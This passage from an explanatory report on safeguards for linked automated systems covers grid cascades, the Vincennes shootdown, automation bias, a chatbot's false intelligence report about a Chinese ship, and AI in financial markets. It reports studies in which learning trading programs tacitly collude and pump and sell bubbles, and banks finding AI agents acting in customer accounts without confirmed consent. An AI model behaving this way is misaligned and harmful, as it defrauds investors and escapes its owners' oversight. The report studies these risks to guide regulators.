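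The 400-kilovolt grid near Granada was at only 417.9 kilovolts when the transformer tripped, but the plants' owners can reply that a protective relay often measures the voltage elsewhere, such as on the other side of a transformer. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that fast changes on the 400-kilovolt side caused excessive voltage on the 220-kilovolt side. It attributes the incident to systemic weaknesses in voltage control and says the number of large conventional generators available to control voltage was the lowest in recent years. The power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review. In April 2026, the Spanish regulator opened proceedings against both the grid operator and power companies, so legal responsibility remains unsettled.

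Even correct settings might not have been enough. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. A plant could therefore follow its rule and still disconnect just above the grid's limit. The usual upper limit elsewhere in Europe, 420 kilovolts, is at least 15 kilovolts below those thresholds. An approver can find this kind of problem by comparing the normal range of one system with the stop threshold of another.

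The grid also had a safer response. At 12:32, only about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity in Spain was connected. Connecting more would have lowered the voltage, but operators had to do it by hand and ran out of time. EPRI describes a disturbance in Sweden in 2022 in which 35 reactors switched automatically in quick succession and helped prevent a collapse. Unlike a plant that disconnects, a reactor that switches on reduces the hazard for everyone, so it makes sense for such measures to act before the stops do.

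### Aligning some triggers and staggering others

Linked systems sometimes need matching triggers and sometimes different ones. If one system can't work without another, their operators should coordinate the stops. For example, an exchange that delays trading in many shares might also delay or slow trading in the funds that hold them. The systems don't need identical thresholds, but each needs to respond to the other's stop.

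Systems that do the same job in parallel should usually stop at different points. Suppose that ten power plants share a grid, that each disconnection raises the voltage by 1 kilovolt, and that a disturbance takes the voltage to 435.5 kilovolts:

- If every plant disconnects at 435 kilovolts, all ten go at once.
- If the thresholds are 435, 436, 437 and so on, the first disconnection takes the voltage to 436.5, which disconnects the second plant. That takes it to 437.5, and the cascade continues through all ten.
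- If the thresholds are 2 kilovolts apart, the first disconnection takes the voltage to 436.5. The second plant's threshold is 437, so the cascade ends there.

Staggering works only if the gap between thresholds is larger than the voltage rise each stop causes. It also requires the last of the ten plants to withstand 453 kilovolts. Where equipment can't tolerate that, designers can stagger the delays instead. One plant might disconnect after half a second and another after two seconds, but this helps only if something lowers the voltage in the meantime. Automatic reactors could do this, but manual ones would probably be too slow.

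The owners also have to accept unequal treatment. The plant with the lowest threshold loses the most business, so no owner will volunteer for it. A grid operator or regulator may have to rotate the thresholds among the plants or pay owners to accept the lower ones.

### Testing the stops together

Testing a stop alone can show whether it works, but a joint test is needed to see how it affects the others. Testers can trigger each stop in a simulation, record how close every other system comes to its own threshold, and repeat the test with the systems starting closer to their thresholds.

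Albustami and Taha developed a method of this kind for power grids. For each possible event, such as the loss of a plant or a reactor, it calculates the voltage at every protective relay over the short period in which the relay could act. It then predicts which plants would disconnect next and searches for the cheapest fast action that would prevent this. On four standard test grids and a simulated grid with 2,000 connection points, the method flagged every event that caused a second disconnection in that period.

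The result is promising, but Albustami and Taha checked it against detailed simulations, not a real blackout. The method also needs the settings of each relay. Where data are missing, it reports that safety can't be established, which is better than assuming a plant will stay connected. In Spain, operators had almost no information about generators smaller than 1 megawatt, including rooftop solar panels, many of which disconnected as the voltage rose.

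Unplanned stops during everyday operation also serve as tests. EPRI says overvoltage protection had frequently disconnected plants and customers in Spain before the blackout. The panel recommends that operators investigate every unexpected disconnection, even harmless ones, and that grid operators and power producers hold regular joint drills. An approver can ask the owners of trading programs or AI agents for similar investigations and drills, since each needless stop shows which threshold triggered it and what else happened at the time.

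### Restarting

Restarting a system can be dangerous even when it stopped safely. After the Iberian blackout, engineers tried to restart several regions from local power stations that can start without outside electricity. Power Magazine lists several attempts that failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, so those regions had to wait for power from neighbouring areas. Local grid companies and power producers also had voice communication failures. Portugal's grid was fully restored shortly after midnight, and Spain's transmission grid at about 4 a.m.

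The panel warns that reconnecting lines with a lot of solar power too early can bring down a small, fragile grid that engineers have just restarted. More generally, operators should restart systems in steps small enough for the other systems to absorb, and name in advance who decides on each step. That person needs a way to communicate that doesn't depend on the stopped systems. The panel recommends at least 24 hours of backup communications that don't use public networks.

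Automatic restarts can be faster than manual ones, but they should depend on market conditions as well as a timer. If a trading program restarts after five minutes, there may be no more buyers than when it stopped. It would be safer to restart the program only when prices are current and enough buyers and sellers are present, with a limit on its first orders.

### When stopping is dangerous

Shutting down an automated system can be dangerous, though many designers treat "off" as the safe state. An air-defence system that stops firing to avoid hitting an airliner leaves people exposed to missiles. An enemy who learns what triggers the stop could also activate it before an attack.

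In such cases, the approver should compare the harm the system might do if left on with the harm that could occur while it is off, including during the restart. A partial stop may be better than a full stop or normal operation. An air-defence unit could stop firing at anything that moves like an aircraft but keep defending against objects whose speed and path no aircraft could match. If several units share a suspected fault, a commander could inspect them in turn while the others provide cover, as long as the partial stop makes those others safe enough to leave on.

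A partial stop has to pass the same joint tests as a full one, because a system with restricted functions may shift more work to the systems connected to it. If the combined systems have no safe state to switch to, a kill switch won't make the combination acceptable. The approver then has to reduce the danger before a crisis, by separating the systems or refusing to connect them.

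## Giving people the time and information to intervene

An approver who can't rely on automatic stops may count on a person to step in. That person can help only if they have enough time before the harm occurs and information that gives them a reason to act.

### A time budget

To intervene, a person has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. The time available runs from the first sign of trouble to the last moment at which the action would still work. An assessor can compare the two:

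> Margin = time available − time to notice, understand, decide and act

The table applies this to two events from earlier sections. The times available are real, but the times a person would need are assumptions.

| | Virginia data centres, 2024 | Mutual fund's selling program, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | 5 seconds | 2 minutes |
| **Understand** | 20 seconds | 5 minutes |
| **Decide** | 10 seconds | 2 minutes |
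| **Act** | 5 seconds | 1 minute |
| **Time available** | 16 seconds | 13 minutes |
| **Margin** | −24 seconds | 3 minutes |

In Virginia, the time to intervene ended with the third voltage dip. Even if an alarm alerted a person instantly, they would need another 35 seconds to respond. The protection therefore has to be automatic, and people can influence it only by choosing its settings beforehand.

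The fund's program ran for about 13 minutes before the exchange's safeguard paused trading. A person who needed ten minutes to respond, including five to understand the problem, could have stopped it with about three minutes to spare. If understanding the problem took eight minutes, there would be no time to spare, and that is quite possible for someone who can see the fund's own orders but not the shortage of buyers. An assessor should take response times from drills and use the slow results, not the average, because people are likely to be slower in a crisis.

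One person may also be the safeguard for several systems. Suppose an operator covers three systems, each alarm takes four minutes to deal with, and each fault causes harm after six. When the systems are tested separately, the operator always deals with the alarm in time. If all three alarms sound at once, the operator finishes with the second after eight minutes and the third after twelve, too late to prevent harm from either.

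### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an F-14 fighter. The cruiser had Aegis, an advanced system that combines radar, computers and missiles, and it was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the ship's recorded data with what the crew reported:

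| Time (UTC) | Nautical miles away | Recorded altitude | Events on the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Just after take-off | Radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it unknown, assumed enemy |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet | An operator reports a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 28 | About 7,000 feet | The ship tells its commander that it intends to fire at 20 miles |
| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire, and radio warnings continue |
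| 06:53 | 15 | About 11,000 feet | Reports of falling altitude reach the captain soon afterwards |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 feet | The ship fires two missiles |

Seven minutes and five seconds passed between detection of the aircraft and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, knew about it for only about three minutes and 40 seconds of that time, and most of his attention was on the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn to aim the other threw books and equipment around the control room.

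The F-14 label came from a single reading. Aircraft carry transponders that answer radio queries with a code, and the airliner gave a civilian code throughout. But one operator left his query device pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds after the airliner took off. Military aircraft also used the airport, and one on the ground probably answered. The reading never appeared again, yet the crew put "F-14" on the large screen. When an officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, but the label stayed on the screen.

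Rogers gained about a minute and a half by waiting until the aircraft was 10 miles away instead of 20. The extra time didn't help, because the reports reaching him became less accurate. One operator repeatedly announced that the aircraft was descending when it was climbing. The first such report came 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. His main adviser on air defence could have checked the altitude on his console but trusted the operator. Rogers depended on spoken reports because the large screens couldn't show altitude as it changed.

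Aegis itself recorded the flight correctly. The investigation concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. It also judged that he had acted prudently given the information he had, and partly blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly near a battle.

### The reassigned track number

Warships share their radar pictures over a data link, and each aircraft on the link has a track number. The Vincennes first reported the airliner as track 4474. Another American ship, USS Sides, was tracking it as 4131, and the linked system adopted that number for both ships. According to *The Fog of War*, by the US Navy's chief historian (Cox, 2018), the computer then reassigned 4474 to an American jet that was descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

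The 1988 investigation found that track numbers had not been mixed up, because 4131 had never referred to two aircraft at once. That finding doesn't rule out confusion over 4474. According to the investigation's timeline, an operator called up 4474 at 06:52 and got an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, compared the ship's data with the crew's recollections and found support for Rogers's view that the crew had confused two aircraft.

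The evidence that the number was reused seems strong, but its effect on the decision is less certain. The tapes didn't record what Rogers called up on his own console. Navy medical experts offered another explanation for the false altitude reports: stress led the operator to fit what he saw to the attack he expected. The reused number and the stress could both have contributed.

If Cox is right, both ships' radars worked and the link followed its rules, but a person was still using an old number. Testing either ship alone could not have revealed this. A designer could keep an old number out of use for an hour, or make the system warn anyone who asks for it.

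The crew of the *Sides* also had information that might have prevented the attack. Their captain, David Carlson, saw that the aircraft was climbing steadily and emitting none of the radar signals typical of an F-14. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* explains that, to him, it had not behaved like a combat aircraft. He judged it to be an airliner but, according to Cox, didn't report this because he assumed that the more advanced ship had better information.

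### Petrov's judgement

In 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer detected an apparent American missile launch. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly believed it was a false alarm and decided not to alert his superiors. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, suggests that people have someone like Petrov in mind when they call for human control of nuclear weapons.

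Petrov rejected his computer's false alarm, while the crew of the Vincennes acted on reports that their own system's data contradicted. Because the computer was indicating a launch, Petrov's reason for doubting it had to come from somewhere else. Such a reason could come from a second sensor that works on a different principle, or from knowing how an enemy would probably attack. Without anything like this, an officer can only pass the alarm on or guess.

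Petrov's good judgement also doesn't show how often other people would make the same decision. Another officer might have reported the launch, and if the attack had been real, Petrov's silence would have deprived his superiors of time they needed. An approver should ask what evidence the person on duty would have besides the alarm, and should not assume the person will be as sceptical as Petrov.

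### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or, as the Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* explains, to fail to act because the system gave none.

In a survey experiment in May 2025, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point had to identify targets in an imaginary military operation with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had taken an earlier survey. Defense One (2026) reports that the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to trust a machine when it was wrong, and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI.

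The academy had made people and machines a special theme of its teaching that year, so the result may show that education helps. But the cadets also differed from the public in other ways, and a survey can't reproduce the noise and confusion on the Vincennes. A stronger test would randomly choose which cadets receive the teaching, then give all of them the same task under time pressure.

Military personnel may also trust a machine too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) rebuilt an AI decision aid used for military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The summary quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reports strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially when an attack could cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the system's recommendations reduced the aversion.

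Reports from the war in Gaza suggest the opposite. Keating cites an investigation by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, which found that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for a targeting system called Lavender, although it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. Both findings may be right. Participants in an experiment don't have a commander waiting for targets, and they may examine each recommendation more carefully because they know researchers are studying them.

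A person can often reject a machine's advice and still oversee it poorly. Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations and 5 are wrong. Someone who rejects a fifth of them at random will, on average, stop only one error and discard 19 correct recommendations. Explanations that make this person more trusting would save some of the 19, but could also let through the one error they would have stopped. Studies are most useful to an approver if they report separately how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice.

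### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship because of a false intelligence report, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, an exclusive for CNN published on 18 September. Accounts of their story give this sequence:

1. An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo.
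2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals, and wrongly identified the cargo as components for nuclear weapons.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.
4. Commanders treated the report as accurate. Military aircraft took off and boarding teams got ready.
5. Officials looked at the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

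The story relies on four unnamed sources. One called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Neither the Pentagon nor the special operations command for the Pacific commented, according to TechRadar's *It almost started a war*. Many outlets repeated the story, but they relied on CNN, so the wider coverage doesn't make it more certain.

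Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China with false intel* reports that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Nobody has disclosed what the ship was carrying or what led officials to look again. The danger of war is one source's opinion, and a boarding might have caused only a diplomatic dispute.

Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. That fits the analyst, who apparently accepted the chatbot's answer, but the commanders were in a different position because they received a document in the usual format and presumably took that as a sign that an analyst had checked the contents. The second use of AI produced the correct format but did not ensure that anyone had done so. The tool would have passed a test of whether it writes well-formed reports.

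In both the Vincennes and the Chinese ship cases, a doubtful reading became a firm statement as people passed it on. Rogers heard "F-14" but not that the military code had appeared only once. The commanders read that a ship was carrying nuclear components, with no indication that a chatbot had inferred this. Rogers had minutes to find the mistake. The commanders evidently had longer, because there was time to launch aircraft, but they still needed a reason to check.

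### Three remedies

| Remedy | Vincennes | Chinese ship | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mark where each claim came from** | Show that "F-14" rests on one reading | Show that a chatbot identified the cargo | People may ignore marks that appear on everything |
| **Require independent confirmation** | Check the altitude on a console, or ask the Sides | Have someone compare the claim with the original intelligence | Takes time, and two sources may share an origin |
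| **Set a cautious default** | Hold fire, at some risk to the ship | Follow the ship without boarding it | Waiting can be dangerous |

Marking where a claim came from is the quickest option for the person who has to decide, because someone else does the work beforehand. The mark should stay with the claim when people copy, summarise or reformat it, so it is safer for software to attach it than to rely on each writer to remember. It should also be specific. A commander who reads "chatbot's inference, not checked against the manifest" knows to check the manifest, whereas "Made with AI" could apply to anything from a corrected comma to an invented cargo.

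Confirmation protects against more kinds of error, but only if the sources are independent. Three other people on the Vincennes supported the report that the aircraft was descending, but it isn't clear that they reached that view separately. Asking a second chatbot about the ship might have added little, for the reasons that apply to panels of similar models.

Admiral William Crowe, who reviewed the investigation as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted an officer to confirm important reports, particularly those that change the captain's understanding of the situation just before he fires. He acknowledged that nobody can confirm everything in a battle. He also suggested that the large screen show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. With that display, Rogers could have checked this in a second or two.

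*AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) proposes mandatory human verification of lethal actions, performance reports for the AI, and independent reviews of its failures. The reviews would help, since The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* cites CNN's sources as saying that similar errors had happened before. Mandatory verification is useful only if people have enough time to do it. Someone with ten seconds for a one-minute check will probably just approve the action.

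If time runs out before anyone can confirm a claim, people have to fall back on a default. For the Chinese ship, the choice is fairly easy, because the military could have followed it and boarded later if new evidence appeared. The crew of the Vincennes had no such option. Suppose holding fire against a real attacker would lead to 100 deaths on average, and shooting down an airliner would kill 290 people. Firing then saves lives on average only if the chance that the aircraft is hostile is above 290 / (290 + 100), or about 74 per cent. If a real attack would also kill 290 people, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. A captain responsible for a crew may not count all lives equally, so governments have a reason to settle the default before a crisis.

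### People also err and escalate

Some defenders of AI decision aids reply that people make the same mistakes without them. The Vincennes case supports this, because the data in the machine were right and the crew's reports were wrong. Some of the danger came from earlier human choices. Cox writes that Rogers was known for handling his ship aggressively and had entered Iranian waters against standing orders after his helicopter reported being under fire. Other officers thought he had put himself in that position. A better aid might still have prevented the shooting, though not those earlier choices.

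Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a crisis simulation programme at Stanford University, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't question their data. But she thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from. It may add to the problem that one analyst with a chatbot can quickly produce many more polished reports than before, while the number of people who can check them may stay the same.

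The reply gives a good reason not to assume that a person makes a system safe, but it doesn't show that the system is safe without one. An approver can run drills to measure the errors made by people alone, by the aid alone, and by people using the aid, all within the time a crisis would allow. The drills should include wrong recommendations from the aid, as well as wrong reports from colleagues where the aid's data contradict the report. If people using the aid catch hardly any of its mistakes, the approver shouldn't count them as a separate safeguard.

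## Deciding on AI decision aids in financial markets

An investor who carefully checks a chatbot's recommendation can still add to a crash if thousands of other people get similar advice in the same hour. Whoever approves AI decision aids in finance therefore needs to know how many people and programs are acting on AI advice, as well as how good the AI is.

### What AI does in finance now

AI can do research or give advice and leave a person to place the order, or it can execute orders itself. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her speech *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms in June 2026 still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but she warned that this could change quickly. Consumers who shopped with AI agents mostly asked for recommendations and made the payments themselves.

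However, programs that learn are already common in trading. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, cite an estimate that machine-learning algorithms account for 60–70 per cent of share trading in the United States and other large markets. Both statements could be true, because a program can learn to time an order without choosing what the firm owns.

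Private investors also use AI mainly for advice. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors, in which 62 per cent used AI tools for investment decisions and 22 per cent used them for help with portfolio decisions.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in Milan on 16 November 2026 that large banks had found AI agents trying to execute transactions in customers' accounts. The banks could not confirm that the agents were genuine or that the customers had consented. According to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026), Barr did not name the banks or say how many incidents there were.

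### A run on a simulated fund

In an experiment that the European Central Bank published as a working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, let AI investors decide whether to withdraw from a fund. The fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom can withdraw early. Anyone who withdraws gets 1. Anyone who stays gets:

> Payoff from staying = 2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*)

Here θ is the strength of the fund's investments, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *W* is the number of others who withdraw. The 1.25 is there because the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1, and those who stay bear the loss.

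If θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 when nobody else leaves, 1.00 when 20 others leave and 0.79 when all 29 others leave, so it is best to stay if the others stay and to leave if they leave. The best choice depends on the others only when θ is between 0.5 and a level just under 0.77. Below that range leaving is always best, and above it staying is always best.

Anand and colleagues tried two kinds of AI. The first was Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error what each action is worth. The second was R1, a language model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. They prompted R1 separately for each of the 30 investors, giving it the same instructions and the formula each time. Some versions of the game also had default risk. In those, the fund pays either 2 or nothing, and θ is the chance that it pays.

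| | Weak fund (θ below 0.5) | Intermediate | Strong fund (θ above 0.77) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trial-and-error learners, no default risk** | All withdraw | All withdraw below about 0.56, all stay above it | All stay |
| **Trial-and-error learners, default risk** | All withdraw | Most or all withdraw | Most or all withdraw, unless default is impossible |
| **Language models, with or without default risk** | All withdraw | Divided | All stay |

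When Anand and colleagues tested a single investor of either kind, without default risk, it correctly switched from leaving to staying at about 0.5. Nothing in that result indicated that 30 language models would disagree.

### Why the learners fled and the language models disagreed

Default risk doesn't change the average payoff, so it shouldn't affect an investor who cares only about that average. It affected the learners because of how they update their estimates. After each round, the new estimate is nine-tenths of the old one plus one-tenth of the latest payoff.

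When θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, staying is worth 1.6 on average, but five defaults in a row would cut a learner's estimate from 1.6 to 0.94, below the sure payment of 1. The chance of such a run is only 1 in 3,125, but the training lasted 500,000 rounds. After such a run, the learner withdraws, gets 1 every time and is unlikely to discover its mistake, because it experiments less as training goes on.

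A default also hits every learner that stayed in that round, so many can leave together. Once all the others leave, staying is worth only about 1.05 on average, and a single default pushes an accurate estimate back below 1. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself once and avoids cold stoves too.

The language models had no such history. They compared average payoffs, and their written reasoning showed that they had calculated almost exactly how many withdrawals would make leaving worthwhile. But they had no reason to expect one outcome over another. When θ was 0.55, some assumed the others would choose the best joint outcome, and stayed. Others assumed that half would leave, or planned for the worst case, and withdrew.

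Giving each model a slightly different private estimate of θ made them reason alike, and all of them predicted that the others would withdraw below some cut-off. At θ = 0.55, 14 stayed and 16 withdrew, but the split now came from their different estimates, so someone who knew the estimates could have predicted it.

In an interview about the experiment, Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) describes language models as the safer choice for stability and Q-learning as the more predictable one. The evidence for Q-learning's weakness is stronger than the evidence that language models are safe. The cause is visible in the update rule, and it could affect any learner that avoids an action after a few bad results. The language models had an easy task, in which they knew the exact formula, made one decision and faced no falling prices or alarming news. An approver should ask what losses a learning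 program had in training and whether it had enough chances afterwards to correct what it learned from them.

### What makes many portfolios sell together

Kohli's model, published in October 2026, simulates household savings managed by AI. Each client has an agent that forms a view of the market, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. Half the agents reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30 per cent halve them once the client's portfolio has fallen 15 per cent from its peak.

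The theory has two parts, and the first is about how many independent opinions the agents have. With a very large number of clients, the figure is:

> Independent opinions = 1 / ((1 − *h*) × (*r* + (1 − *r*)*H*))

*H* measures how concentrated the market for AI models is, and equals 1 if everyone uses the same provider. The share of their opinions that different models have in common is *r*, and the share of an agent's view that comes from its client's circumstances is *h*. With *H* at 0.66, *r* at 0.48 and *h* at 0.4, the views of millions of clients' agents amount to about two independent opinions. Even if the market were perfectly divided among providers, the number of independent opinions would rise only to 3.5.

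The second part is the loop gain, which is proportional to the share of the market that the agents manage. The simplest version of the model therefore has a critical share at which runaway selling begins. Kohli finds no such point in the full model with realistic settings. In that model, quadrupling the amount sold only doubles the effect on prices, so cascades limit themselves.

Kohli calibrated the model with daily returns on 20 large American companies from 1990 to 2022, measured shares of chatbot use, and published figures on how often households trade, but assumed the share of the market that AI agents manage. The main result is the size of a bad five-day fall caused by the agents, meaning a fall exceeded in only 1 in 100 five-day periods. It is 0.6 per cent if agents manage 1 per cent of the market, 1.4 per cent if they manage 5 per cent, and 2.2 per cent if they manage 15 per cent.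 Automated advisers that have the same opinions but review each client only monthly cause falls roughly half to two-thirds as large.

The agents do the most damage in fast crashes. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing a tenth of the market, the agents deepened the total fall by 8.6 percentage points. In a replay of 2008, they sold early and bought back before the bottom, so the market's low was 1.5 points shallower. They hardly changed everyday volatility, so a regulator who watched only volatility would miss the danger.

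Kohli then compared remedies, with agents managing 5 per cent of the market:

| Remedy | Change in the agents' bad five-day fall |
|---|---|
| **Ten equal AI providers** | No measurable change |
| **Strong random variation in each agent's opinions** | 12 per cent larger |
| **Trades spread over five days** | 24 per cent smaller |
| **A cap on the agents' total trading when it becomes heavy** | 35 per cent smaller |
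| **Different settings for each agent's risk rules** | 52 per cent smaller |
| **The last three together** | 63 per cent smaller |

Adding providers didn't help because opinions mostly move money between shares. An agent with a low opinion of carmakers may sell them and buy banks, whereas a risk rule makes it sell everything at once. Having several providers still limits the damage if one of them goes wrong. When a provider serving 80 per cent of the agents gave a falsely pessimistic reading, the simulated market fell by 1.05 per cent, compared with 0.19 per cent when the provider was one of ten of equal size.

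The best remedy also depends on the rule the agents follow. If every agent reacts to volatility, different settings reduce the fall by 65 per cent, while slower trading reduces it by 19 per cent. If every agent reacts to losses, slower trading reduces the fall by 34 per cent, while different settings have no clear effect.

The estimated sizes of these falls deserve little confidence because the preprint has a single author, its agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, and its other investors don't respond strategically. A hedge fund that expected the agents to sell might buy from them and soften the fall, or sell first and worsen it. The conclusion that the combined remedies help is better supported, because they reduced the fall by 59 to 70 per cent under all 14 alternative sets of assumptions that Kohli tried.

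Kohli recommends measuring all the agents together instead of firm by firm. Across simulated markets, a measure based on their total trading, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in later falls, while the concentration of AI providers accounted for none. No single firm has the data for this measure, but firms could combine encrypted totals without revealing any client's trades.

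### Programs that plan ahead

The fund's investors and Kohli's agents react to events, but a program that plans can also try to cause them. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes simulations run with Winston Dou and Yan Ji in which learning programs trade on private information about an asset. In the first set, the programs learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which raised their profits and made the market less liquid.

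The programs did this without communicating. When prices were fairly free of random noise, each program learned that if it traded too aggressively, the price would pass a certain point and the others would become aggressive too. In very noisy markets, a learning error had the same result, because a few bad experiences led the programs to abandon aggressive strategies. This is similar to the hot stove effect, except that here the error increased the programs' profits.

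The second set of programs could anticipate how their trades would affect later prices. After good news, they bought together, pushing the price above the asset's real value and attracting investors who follow trends. They then sold to those investors and let the price fall. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) explains that such a scheme should be difficult because each participant gains by abandoning the plan once a large bubble exists, and if no large bubble forms, the others can hardly punish someone who broke it. The programs still found the strategy when trend-following was strong.

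Goldstein argues that these results are credible for real markets because a program can't detect whether it is in a laboratory. That answers only part of the objection, since a program could behave consistently and still fail to collude among the thousands of changing rivals in a real market. But he is right that studying each program in isolation isn't enough. A program's strategy develops in response to the others, so the approver can't inspect it before the programs interact.

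### What the present rules leave uncovered

Most controls on automated trading apply to one firm or one exchange. In the United States, brokers must check orders before they reach an exchange and block those that exceed set financial limits or look like errors. European Union rules require firms to test their trading algorithms before use and to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Exchanges also set their own price bands and trading pauses.

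These controls can stop a faulty program like those in earlier sections, but they don't limit what many sound programs do together. If 200 brokers each allow $50 million of sales in an hour, $10 billion of sales can reach the market without any broker breaking a limit. A firm can test its program in a simulated crash, but it doesn't have its rivals' programs, so it can't test how they would react to its own. A market-wide circuit breaker applies to every firm, but only after prices have fallen a long way.

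These rules largely don't cover advice, because if a chatbot tells a million people to sell and they all do, none of them is running a trading algorithm. Planning programs expose another gap. Goldstein points out that regulators have traditionally looked for communication or intent before acting against collusion, but these programs can collude without either.

### Breeden and Barr

Breeden thinks the question for regulators has widened from whether firms can use AI models well to whether the financial system can observe and contain what the models do. She worries that AI agents may respond alike to the same trigger, and that their objectives may drift from what their owners or the public want. She also thinks people cannot realistically supervise every action the agents take. The Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank on simulations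 to find out which features of an agent lead to herding.

Seers's Reuters report, *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, presents Breeden's speech as a possible shift after the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient. Breeden was more cautious, saying only that more sophisticated governance "may be needed". Two months earlier, the Bank had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

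Barr warned that a crisis might develop if traders with similar models reacted to the same news at once, or if customers' agents emptied a bank within minutes. For agents that act in customers' accounts, he called for strict authentication, explicit consent to each action, technical limits on what an agent can do, and rules that make agents respect norms and values. According to Infobae, he was speaking for himself and said he was optimistic about AI in the long run.

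Authentication and consent would stop impostors but not a run by genuine agents. Suppose a bank holds $10 billion of deposits and can raise $1.5 billion in cash within an hour. If customers with a fifth of the deposits have agents that react to the same rumour, the agents could request $2 billion within minutes. Even if every transfer were authorised, the bank would run out of cash. A technical limit that let each agent move at most half its customer's balance in a day would cut the first day's outflow to $1 billion, though some customers would have to wait for money they needed.

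Barr's speech followed a Federal Reserve survey in which 87 per cent of contacts named AI as an important risk to the financial system. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* lists their worries as cyberattacks, complicated financing and disappointing AI profits, so the figure is weak evidence about the risks of trading programs.

### A market-wide off switch

In her speech, Breeden raised the possibility of a switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She presented it as one of several research questions, not a proposal, and it had no design or legal basis.

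The first difficulty would be knowing what to switch off. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data showing which traders rely on which algorithms, and an order doesn't show whether it came from a language model, a fixed rule or a person. Switching off only the AI would also remove any AI that was buying, as the automatic pauses of May 2010 removed buyers from the share market. In a bank run, switching off customers' AI agents would in effect restrict withdrawals for the people who use them.

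Kohli's cap on total trading is a milder alternative because it slows the agents without removing them. On its own it was active on about 15 per cent of days, which would irritate many clients. Combined with slower trading and varied risk rules, it was active on only 0.7 per cent of days.

Danielsson (2024) proposes that the authorities respond as fast as the market by using their own AI, direct links to private firms' AI and automated crisis facilities. These could provide support before a person understood the problem, but the authorities' system would then interact with the firms' systems and would need to be tested jointly with them.

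### The case for automation

Defenders of automated trading argue that it makes markets more liquid in normal times, since programs can quote prices continuously and respond to news immediately. Learning programs may also make prices more accurate. *Deep Learning to Trade* (Sangiorgi, 2025) cites research showing that machine learning can extract information about future returns, but also notes the concern that similar strategies could make markets fragile. In *A Policymaker’s View Of Financial Stability* (2025), Lisa Cook, another Federal Reserve governor, expects that generative AI in trading could both increase and decrease stability.

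In a theoretical model, Banerjee and Szydlowski (2025) show that a Q-learning trader can make prices more volatile and still leave investors better off on average. This can happen when investors have a strong need to share risk, because the trader takes the other side of their trades.

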